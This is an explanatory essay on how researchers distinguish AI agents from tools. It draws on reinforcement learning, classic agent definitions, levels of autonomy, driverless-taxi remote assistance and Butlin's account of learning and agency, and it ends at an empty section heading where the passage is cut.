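# What makes an AI system an agent rather than a tool: autonomy, learning and goals in robots and game-playing systems

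## What do "agent" and "tool" mean when said of an AI system?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A tool extends what its user can do, and the user supplies the goal and decides when and how to use it. A robot that finds its own way around a warehouse seems to be an agent, and a pocket calculator a tool. Many systems are harder to classify, and since the 1990s researchers have argued over which properties matter: working without someone's direction, learning from experience, or pursuing a goal.

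A chess engine shows the difficulty of classifying a program as an agent or a tool. Stockfish, a strong free engine, analyses positions and computes moves, but it needs a separate program to display the board and pass moves in and out. An analyst writing up an old game can set up a position, read the engine's suggestion, and accept or reject it. The same engine can also play games itself. The chess site Lichess gives programs their own accounts, and a developer whose engine supports UCI, a common protocol for chess engines, can use a ready-made bridge program to connect it to the site and have it play there.

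Very little changes inside the engine between analysis and a match. The chess programmer H. G. Muller explains in the forum discussion *Analysis under UCI* that the interface decides whether a given search command serves a game or an analysis. The protocol does have a flag that the interface should set during analysis and clear during play. The difference is what happens to the output. During analysis, a person reads the move and decides what to do with it. In the match, the bridge program plays the move, the opponent answers, and the engine receives a new position that its own move helped to create.

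One could call the engine a tool in both cases because the code is the same, an agent in both because it picks winning moves, or a tool that became part of an agent when someone connected it to a larger system. Each answer follows from a definition that somebody has seriously proposed.

### Observation, action, observation

The match has a loop in it, and most accounts of agents start from that loop. The usual formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error to get more reward over time. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, divide time into steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. The history of the whole affair then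 runs

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

The environment is everything outside the agent. A single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, describes it by giving the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy describes the agent by giving the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its control program distinguishes only two battery levels, high and low. At either level the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A policy here is a table with one action for each battery level, for instance "high: search; low: recharge". Whether this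 policy is good depends on the rewards and probabilities. Suppose the battery survives a low-battery search half the time, and a search that it survives brings in two cans on average. Then the expected immediate reward for searching is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, so going home is better, because it gives a reward of 0 and restores the battery.

A policy is judged by its total reward over time, so it can give up a can now for a full battery later. For chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto warn against also rewarding captures, since a program might then find ways to capture pieces but lose the game. They also propose the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. But a system that scores well on a reward may or may not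 be pursuing anything.

Where to draw the line between agent and environment depends on which decisions one wants to study. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment, which normally includes a robot's motors and sensors. In their book's *Introduction*, they describe an agent that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot. Its environment is the rest of the robot and the robot's surroundings. The choice matters quite a lot for the chess engine, because one can draw the line around the engine alone or around the engine and its bridge.

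A programmer can write a policy by hand, but most policies of interest are now learned. In supervised learning, a system learns the right output for each input from examples with known answers. For example, a program trained on thousands of photographs that people have marked "can" or "no can" learns to sort new ones. Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the examples are actions, as when a program learns from grandmasters' games to predict the move a grandmaster would make. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of known answers. It might play game after game, receive +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and shift towards the moves that led to wins.

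A reinforcement learner's own choices determine what it learns from. It therefore has to balance moves that have worked before against moves it has not yet tried. Sutton and Barto note that this trade-off does not arise in supervised learning in its pure form. Developers may stop training a system before they release it, whichever method they used. The released system then has a frozen policy, which can keep observing and acting for years without changing.

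### Three definitions and what they let in

The broadest of the classic definitions comes from the field's best-known textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Because the definition requires only that one can view a system this way, it covers even a hand-held calculator, which perceives the keystrokes "2 + 2 =" and chooses the action of displaying "4". Russell and Norvig accept that the calculator could be described this way, but add that the description would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else.

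By this definition, the chess engine is still an agent when an analyst uses it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, object that the definition depends entirely on what counts as an environment, sensing and acting. If taking input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes some programs from others.

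A thermostat certainly qualifies as an agent. Wooldridge (1999), in a textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, describes it as having a sensor that signals either "too cold" or "temperature OK", two actions, heating on and heating off, and a rule that connects the signals to the actions. The results of its actions are uncertain, as they are in the real world generally, since the heating may have no effect if someone has left the door open. Wooldridge accepts that any control system can therefore count as an agent, and reserves the stricter requirements for *intelligent* agents.

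Those requirements descend from a list that Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings published in 1995, at that time as a definition of "agent" in general. It has four items:

- Autonomy: the system works without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly people, in some kind of language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
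- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal and does not merely respond.

The thermostat reacts, but it has no language, and it would be a stretch to say that it takes initiative when it switches. Wooldridge's later chapter explains why the last two items, reacting to change and pursuing goals, are hard to combine. Pursuing a goal is easy by itself. Any ordinary procedure does so in the sense that, if certain conditions hold when it starts, a certain result holds when it ends. But the procedure keeps running even if those conditions fail halfway through. A purely reactive system is also easy to build, but it never sticks to anything long enough to finish it. It is hard to build a system that keeps to a plan but drops it once it has become pointless. Social ability fits the list less well. A robot working alone would fail this test even if it acted perfectly well, while Franklin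 and Graesser wonder whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive language might barely pass.

Wooldridge also contrasts agents with software objects in the programmer's sense. An object controls its own data but not its own behaviour, because once it offers a function to other programs, they can call that function whenever they like. A chess engine is in the same position, both at the desk and in the match, since it searches when an interface sends the command "go". By that test the engine alone never becomes an agent, though the engine and its bridge together might.

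Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of "agent" that excluded ordinary programs without requiring agents to converse. They define an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to some environment and keeps sensing and acting there to further its own agenda, with its actions influencing what it will sense later. It does not need anyone else to supply its input or use its output. A payroll program does not qualify, because the payments it issues do not normally alter what it reads next, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and makes corrections on the fly might well qualify, even though the task is the same.

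This definition separates the two uses of the chess engine more clearly than the other two definitions do. The analyst has to give the engine positions and interpret its replies, but in the match the engine and bridge together don't need anyone to do either.

However, "its own agenda" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because a designer may have supplied the agenda. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose single drive is to do as George tells it. They count it as autonomous, if only just, because consulting George and obeying him are its agenda. This is very close to describing a tool. The thermostat and a bacterium also meet this definition, and Franklin and Graesser concede that it gives strange results in extreme cases. They also hold that a system is an agent only relative to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

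### Acting, acting for someone, and the label on a product

Some of the confusion over the word "agent" is older than computing. In 1897 Lord Herschell, a British judge, complained that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". Kolt (2025) quotes him in *Governing AI Agents*, a study of what we can learn about AI from the law of agency. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and Benthall and Clark (2025) remark in *Validity Is What You Need* that in this basic sense anything that does anything is an agent. The definitions above are all attempts to narrow this sense.

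In law and business, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Franklin and Graesser point out that whoever acts in another's place must also act, so the legal sense presupposes the basic one. But the two senses differ on control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an authoritative summary of American agency law, describes an agent as acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, with the consent of both. Outside control is therefore part of being a legal agent, though it counts against a system's being an agent in the computer scientist's sense. The *Restatement* also says that "at present" a computer program cannot be an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", or tools. For now, then, an engineer can correctly call a system an agent while a court correctly treats it as a tool. Kolt cites several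 scholars who already disagree with the *Restatement*, some of whom argue that the case for treating software as a legal agent grows with its autonomy.

Benthall and Clark argue that "agentic AI", as the industry uses the phrase, is a product label for a way of delivering software, in which a company installs an application that carries out several connected steps inside a business. A robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown creatures would not be agentic AI in this sense. Vendors also describe a series of calls to a language model as a "multi-agent system", though Benthall and Clark see it as an ordinary program divided into subroutines. They call this usage "watered down". Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found the word "agent" applied to systems ranging from those that answer a single prompt to customer-support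 systems that work through many steps.

Leading developers also disagree about what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which combines the basic sense of the word with something like the legal one. Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", without mentioning on whose behalf they act.

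Anthropic's wording also shows that an agent can have tools. In this literature, a tool is a function that an agent can call, and Kolt's examples include search engines, spreadsheets and even chatbots. The agent usually runs in an agent loop, a program that lets a language model act, receive the result and act again until a task is done. If such a system has access to Stockfish, it can consult the engine just as the analyst did, and the engine is then the program's tool. "Tool" here means a role that a thing plays for a user, and the user need not be a person. Kolt also uses roles to distinguish tools from "actors", and counts a language model as a tool when a person decides whether to use one, which one to use, and for what narrow task.

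### The complaint that the word is diluted

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks the confusion over the word has begun to do harm. Bent points to two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. In one, a hierarchy of language models makes medical decisions. In the other, reinforcement learning trains controllers to play hide and seek and to find treasure. A benchmark built for the first kind of system would be of little use for evaluating the second, yet benchmarks for either kind could be called agent benchmarks. An advocacy group has also published a two-part definition, with one part borrowed from OpenAI, and writers on public policy already cite it. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

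Bent's remedy is a threshold with a graded scale above it. To count as an agent, a system must meet three requirements. The first is a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. The second is goal-directed behaviour, which for Bent means planning and carrying out several steps towards an objective that adapts to circumstances. The third is state awareness, a representation of the current situation that the system keeps up to date and retains between interactions. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, but simple chatbots, classifiers and old-fashioned expert systems with fixed responses do not. Language models with access to tools may or may not qualify, depending on their design.

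The threshold excludes the calculator, but some of its other effects are hard to defend. Bent contrasts adaptive goals with "fixed optimization targets", which seems to rule out a chess program, since winning at chess is a fixed target. Bent's example of an inventory system that keeps one core goal and varies its approach suggests a milder reading, under which a chess program would qualify. The state requirement is also a problem, because a program that receives the complete position at every move can play well without remembering the previous one. It would be strange if that alone stopped it from being an agent. Bent excludes expert systems partly because they do not learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements, yet accepts the vacuum cleaner as an agent while describing it as unable to improve with experience.

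Bent considers the objection that stricter boundaries could exclude useful research, and answers that the current broad use of "agent" already hinders scientific discussion more than it helps, while a graded scale keeps some of the old flexibility. A more practical objection is that a field with no central authority will not change its habits. Bent replies that nobody needs to enforce the change, because researchers can state where a system falls on five scales (environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time) and will do so if they find it useful. The practical objection has held up fairly well so far. When Lassiter and Bent surveyed ways to measure the same five dimensions a year later, they still began by observing that the term has no standard definition.

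Three properties recur in these disputes: autonomy, or how far a system works without a person directing or approving its steps; learning through interaction; and the pursuit of a goal. The chess engine shows that one can change without the others. Moving it from the analyst's desk to the match makes it much more autonomous. Its learning doesn't change, because a given release of Stockfish plays with whatever its developers built and trained into it, whoever is using it. Its search for a winning move is also the same in both places, so if that search counts as pursuing a goal in the match, it counts as pursuing one at the desk too.

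## How much must a system do alone before it stops being a tool?

Playing a match gives the chess engine one kind of autonomy, but people use the word for at least four things: running without intervention, choosing how to reach a goal, choosing the goal itself, and relying on one's own experience. A system can have one of these with little or none of the others.

Once someone loads a washing machine and presses a button, it fills, heats, turns, drains and spins for the next hour without help. But it chooses nothing, since the manufacturer fixed the steps and the owner picked the programme. A satellite navigation system in an ordinary car does choose how to reach the destination, because it works out a route, and a new one if the driver misses a turn. However, the driver has to carry out every instruction.

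Fewer systems choose their own goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people still set the goals of most AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and an engineer gives a coding system its task. The system chooses the sub-goals and the plan. It is hard to think of a system that chooses its goals but has no other kind of autonomy. A robot that picked its own practice exercises, but needed a person to plan and approve each attempt, would come close, though there is little reason to build one. Whether something counts as a goal or a means also depends on which system is being described. Finding a dataset is a means for a system that has to write a report, but it is the goal for the part of that system that does the search.

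In their textbook, Russell and Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned itself. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with supervision. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary has some, although the owner accepts or ignores every word it suggests. A chess program that judges positions by rules its programmers wrote has almost none, even if it plays whole tournaments unattended. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a great deal. Chai and Railton repeat its developers' argument that it played better as they removed human input.

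These senses of autonomy are easy to confuse. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 papers on governing AI agents and found that many authors rely on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy when they discuss systems that complete complex tasks independently. But a system can complete tasks independently by strictly following its designer's knowledge, and a system that learned everything from experience may still need a person's approval at each step.

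### Levels of autonomy, and who holds authority

Feng and colleagues (2025) deal only with supervision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed a system to operate without its user's involvement, and grade it by the role left to the user. To illustrate the grades, they imagine one system whose model, tools and request are fixed. The request is for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

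| Level | User's role | What the system does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on demand | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences and expert advice | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
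| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only for things like passwords and consequential actions | Gives or refuses consent and supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and finds a way around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Because the model is equally capable in every row, Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak system can have a lot if its job is simple enough. Their example of a weak system is a program whose only tool is a calculator, which could do sums all day with nobody watching.

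The proposed test for measuring autonomy separates autonomy from ability less cleanly. An evaluator first runs the system on a set of tasks without help, and the system counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. A system would lose a level or more if it was designed to always stop for permission, but also if it never stopped and wasn't good enough to finish alone. Developers can limit a system's autonomy to less than its abilities allow, but they gain little by giving it more than that.

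Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, judges autonomy by whether anyone holds a mandate over the system, meaning a revocable authorisation that sets out what it may do on their behalf. Ferreira would therefore not call even the level 5 report-writer autonomous. A coding agent working for a developer is "delegated", however long it runs unattended. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous because it acts for nobody, even though programmers gave it its goal and a company owns it and can switch it off. Ferreira treats the owner's power to stop a machine as separate from a mandate holder's authority over what it may do.

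Unlike a count of interventions, this explains why an employee who hasn't heard from the boss for a month still works for the boss. It also assigns responsibility to whoever holds the mandate, or to the owner if nobody does. But it seems a rather poor guide to what a system does by itself. The game-playing program may never act outside a closed simulation, and the people who started it can stop the run and change the reward whenever they like, which looks a lot like authority over it. The coding agent might have access to a company's servers and do serious damage before anyone thought of revoking its mandate.

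### A surgeon's robot and a taxi with helpers

In most robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon sits at a console near the patient and moves hand controls, and small instruments inside the patient copy the movements. The machine can scale the movements down and filter out tremor, but the surgeon chooses the goal, the means and practically every movement. The robot extends what the surgeon can do, as any tool does. A household robot that someone steers through a headset is a tool for the same reason, even if it has a head and two arms and the operator is in another city.

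Driverless vehicles also have remote human helpers, but these mostly give advice or approve choices. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their helpers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers can only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, helpers suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so their role is close to that of Feng and colleagues' approvers.

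The people who assist a Waymo taxi remotely act more like consultants. According to Waymo's reply, the car sends them a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, stays in control while it waits, and can reject their advice. They answer within seconds, but in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before the answer arrives. Tesla allows the most direct control. As a last resort, its staff may drive a stopped car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and while they do, the taxi is a remote-controlled car.

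All seven companies refused to say how often people step in, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). But Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. In February 2026 it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock adds up to 11,760 working hours a week, so the average ride can take up at most about a minute and three quarters of a helper's time. That is far too little for anyone to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for several short questions per ride. Waymo has kept growing since then, and in September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

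California publishes a count of "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes control of a test car because of a technology failure or some other concern. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog uses the state's data to give averages of 19,234 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 60,682 for Zoox and 646 for Nuro. The counts come from testing, so they don't measure how often a taxi in service sends a question to a remote helper.

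A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed more clearly what the helpers do, because for a few hours there weren't enough of them. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that they can go, and wait for the reply. From about 5 pm, requests came in much faster than usual and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service just before 6 pm.

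Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them in ordinary traffic jams. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. So the cars did nearly all of the driving but still depended on people, because Waymo had designed them to wait. The remedy fits Feng and colleagues' claim quite well. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions and become more autonomous without getting better at steering or braking.

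Waymo's distinction between advice and control looked weaker three weeks later. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Every company had assured Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this incident as a reason to doubt that. A car can reject bad advice only if its own information contradicts the advice strongly enough; otherwise the adviser in effect decides what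 the car does.

### How a loop turns one answer into many actions

A language model on its own does very little alone. It receives a text, produces a continuation, and stops. An agent loop changes this without changing the model. Suppose a programmer wants to repair some software that fails one of its tests:

1. The loop program sends the model the programmer's request and a list of available tools, such as "run the tests", "read a file" and "edit a file".
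2. The model produces a piece of text that requests a tool, in this case "run the tests".
3. The loop program recognises the request, runs the tests, and adds the result to the text. One test failed, in the code that reads dates.
4. The loop program sends the longer text back to the model, which now requests the file that contains this code.
5. The cycle continues through an edit and another run of the tests. It ends when the model produces an answer without a tool request, or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps.

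In symbols, let $c_t$ be the text at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output, and $o_t$ the result that comes back. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training has fixed. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

where $\sim$ means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, and $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The weights $\theta$ carry no subscript $t$ because they stay the same throughout. At step 30 the model is exactly the one that would have answered a single question, but it now receives a text full of results that its own earlier outputs brought about. This is a frozen policy in the cycle of observation and action that Sutton and Barto describe, except that no reward arrives. The loop program does the job that the bridge program did for the chess engine.

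The loop program also controls how much the system does alone. A developer can make it ask the user before every edit, before deletions only, or never, and so move the same model up or down Feng and colleagues' levels. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the same point about products. Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while people can configure the coding agent Claude Code to carry out many steps from one prompt, and even to skip its requests for permission. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed ten steps at most before a person intervened. Such limits are useful because uncaught errors accumulate. If each step goes right 99 times in 100 and nobody catches the errors, a run of 100 steps is free of errors only about 37% of the time. An agent can do better by checking its own work, as the one in the example does when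 it runs the tests again.

How much a system does alone is separate from what it can do, which Stein calls its action space. Stein tried to measure this space by collecting 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting tools to agents. A language model sorted them into tools that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something outside the system (action), for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Human checkers agreed with 81% of these labels.

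Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise. Software development accounts for about 90% of downloads. Tools for high-stakes work are fewer and usually cover its less risky parts. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Payments are an exception, as the number of servers (bundles of tools) that can make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

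A download shows that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the data exclude companies' private tools. Even a perfect count would not measure autonomy, since a payment tool might send money at once or wait for someone to press "confirm". Still, the trend matters because a system that can only read and analyse leaves any change in the world to its user, and developers are increasingly installing tools that remove this limit.

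### Autonomy without goals, and agents under supervision

Running unattended doesn't make a washing machine an agent, and Chai and Railton's definition of autonomy helps explain why. They list seven capacities that make up agency, and the last, autonomy, is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. Those six include representing one's surroundings, having goals and learning from results. A motion-sensitive light can work unattended for years, but it has hardly any of these capacities to exercise. The goal of clean clothes seems to belong to the washing machine's manufacturer and owner rather than to the machine, because a simple machine runs the same cycle with an empty drum.

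Close supervision doesn't prevent a system from being an agent. A coding agent whose user has to approve every command still reads an error message, settles on a likely cause and proposes an edit. If the user refuses, it proposes something else. The user can stop it at any point but has not chosen any of its steps. The same is true of people. A legal agent is under someone's control by definition. A trainee surgeon operates while a senior colleague watches and may step in at any moment, but nobody would call the trainee an instrument.

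Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends more on what the person contributes than on how often. The surgeon at the console supplies the thousands of movements the robot makes, and without the surgeon the robot has nothing to do. The coding agent's user only approves or rejects its proposals. The agent also stops if the user walks away, but it leaves a proposal on the screen. By this standard, even a level 1 assistant has a little agency when it suggests a search that nobody asked for, while a washing machine that runs unattended for an hour has none.

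How much the user and the agent each contribute can change while the official arrangement stays the same. A user who refuses nine proposals out of ten, with detailed comments on each, is choosing the steps and using the agent as a source of ideas. A bored user may approve everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues worry about this at level 4, where the user has little else to do. They also note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

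## Does an agent have to learn, and to keep learning?

When a coding agent reads an error message and tries a different repair, it relies on abilities that its language model learned before anyone installed it. The model's weights usually stay fixed after that. A washing machine's programme is fixed too, but engineers wrote it, whereas the model acquired its abilities by learning. Some philosophers think this difference in origin helps to settle whether each can be an agent. Other researchers ask whether a system would still adapt if circumstances changed. By that standard, a system may stop being an agent once its developers stop it from learning.

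### Dretske's test

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that a system has to learn before thought can govern what it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks Dretske's test into three conditions. An output counts as an action if:

1. the system has internal states that go together with some feature of its environment;
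2. it learns to produce the output when it is in one of those states;
3. it learns this partly because the states go together with the feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking because the state is a reliable sign of red pellets. Dretske would therefore say the bird now believes there is a red pellet in front of it and acts on the belief.

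A thermostat also has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but a manufacturer made the connection. Evolution made the equivalent connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so neither passes Dretske's test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from design or evolution. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents, but Butlin admits that this is unsatisfying by itself. Russell and Norvig's idea that autonomy means independence from a designer's knowledge gives Dretske's view some further support. For the most part, though, Butlin grants Dretske the point and goes on to ask what kind of learning an agent needs.

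The essay *Feedback is central to agency* sets a weaker requirement. It counts a thermostat as an adaptive system because the designers built feedback into it, and it also counts an imagined car that moves a little to the left whenever a vehicle on its right comes too close. Neither system learns, but both correct for disturbances that nobody predicted in detail.

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore passes the test, although it pursues no goals. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since hearts also have functions and are not agents.

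### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and it outputs joystick moves. After each output, AlexNet receives the right answer, but DQN receives only the change in the score. DQN's moves also change the next screen, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

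Doing well at a game therefore means collecting reward over a whole series of moves. The usual measure is the discounted return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a game character can pick up a coin worth 2 points, which ends the round, or climb a ladder, which earns nothing. At the top of the ladder is a prize worth 10, which also ends the round. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 2 for the coin and $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the ladder. A system that compared only immediate rewards would take the coin every time.

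DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which can find the better choice without anyone labelling it as correct. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows when it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards what it has just found, by adding a fraction of the error

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the new situation and the middle term is the discounted estimate for the best action there. Let all the estimates start at 0, and let the fraction be one half:

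1. The character happens to climb the ladder. The reward is 0 and the estimate for taking the prize is still 0, so nothing changes.
2. It takes the prize. The error is 10, so the estimate for taking the prize rises to 5.
3. In another round it climbs again. The error is now $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25.

The estimate for the coin can never rise above 2, so the system already prefers the ladder. The move that made the prize reachable now gets credit for it.

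Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and builds an argument on it:

1. Agents pursue goals, so they must produce at least some of their outputs because of what those outputs lead to.
2. A system can come to do this only through a process of learning, or of reasoning from what it has learned, that takes in how its outputs change its later inputs.
3. Reinforcement learning takes this in, and supervised learning does not.
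4. So reinforcement learning can produce agents, and supervised learning alone cannot.

The learning doesn't have to involve an explicit model of consequences. A system using a method called Monte Carlo control plays many complete rounds and averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It keeps no record of which situation came next, but Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the situations that an action led to affected the total reward. R-Max, an algorithm at the other extreme, keeps tables of the predicted results of each action and calculates several steps ahead before choosing.

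Those tables are a world model, which lets the system predict what its actions will lead to. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead with such a model are capable of a further form of agency that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. If someone took away the ladder's prize, a system that searched ahead would stop climbing as soon as its model was updated to reflect the change. A plain Q-learner would have to make several fruitless climbs before its estimate for the ladder fell below its estimate for the coin.

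### Planners, slot machines and exact copies

This account excludes some systems that look purposeful. A robot following an efficient maze route written by its programmer makes each turn for the sake of the next, but it has learned nothing. Butlin also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmers supplied, arguing that they have little autonomy. This seems a serious drawback, because two cars might search for a safe path through traffic in the same way, yet only the one that had learned its model from experience would count as acting.

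A second group consists of programs for "multi-armed bandit" problems, named after slot machines. Such a program repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts and has to find out which pays best. It learns from reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin says these programs are not generally agents.

The hardest case for premise 2 is a copy of a trained network. Suppose engineers record what a trained DQN does on every screen, then use supervised learning to train a second network to give the same outputs. The two play identically, but Butlin calls only the first an agent, because the effects of moves on later scores shaped its learning directly and shaped the copy's only through the examples. The reasoning comes from biology, where many philosophers hold that the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that caused natural selection to preserve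 them. In the same way, a history of learning can give a whole system a goal, and with it a standard of success. The original fails by the standard of its training when it makes a losing move, but the copy meets its own standard when it repeats that move, because it was trained to reproduce the original's outputs.

That difference matters for explaining the two systems, but it doesn't affect their opponents, and nobody could detect it by watching the systems play. Someone who knows how a system works now doesn't need its history to predict what it will do next or work out how to stop it.

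Butlin applies the same test to language models. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions had no effect on the text it saw in training. It can write long passages, with each word becoming part of the input for the next, but it has not learned to choose one word so as to make a better one possible later. To learn that, it would need training in which its outputs changed its inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete programming tasks seems to provide both, since an early decision to run the tests can lead to a better repair ten steps later. If so, two coding systems could have the same loop program and tools, yet only one might be an agent, because their developers trained the models differently.

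Butlin prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of cause. On this definition, a system trained by reinforcement learning becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its developers freeze it and it can no longer learn. Butlin also sees some attraction in the alternative view that a system stops being an agent when it is frozen.

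### A mouse on ice

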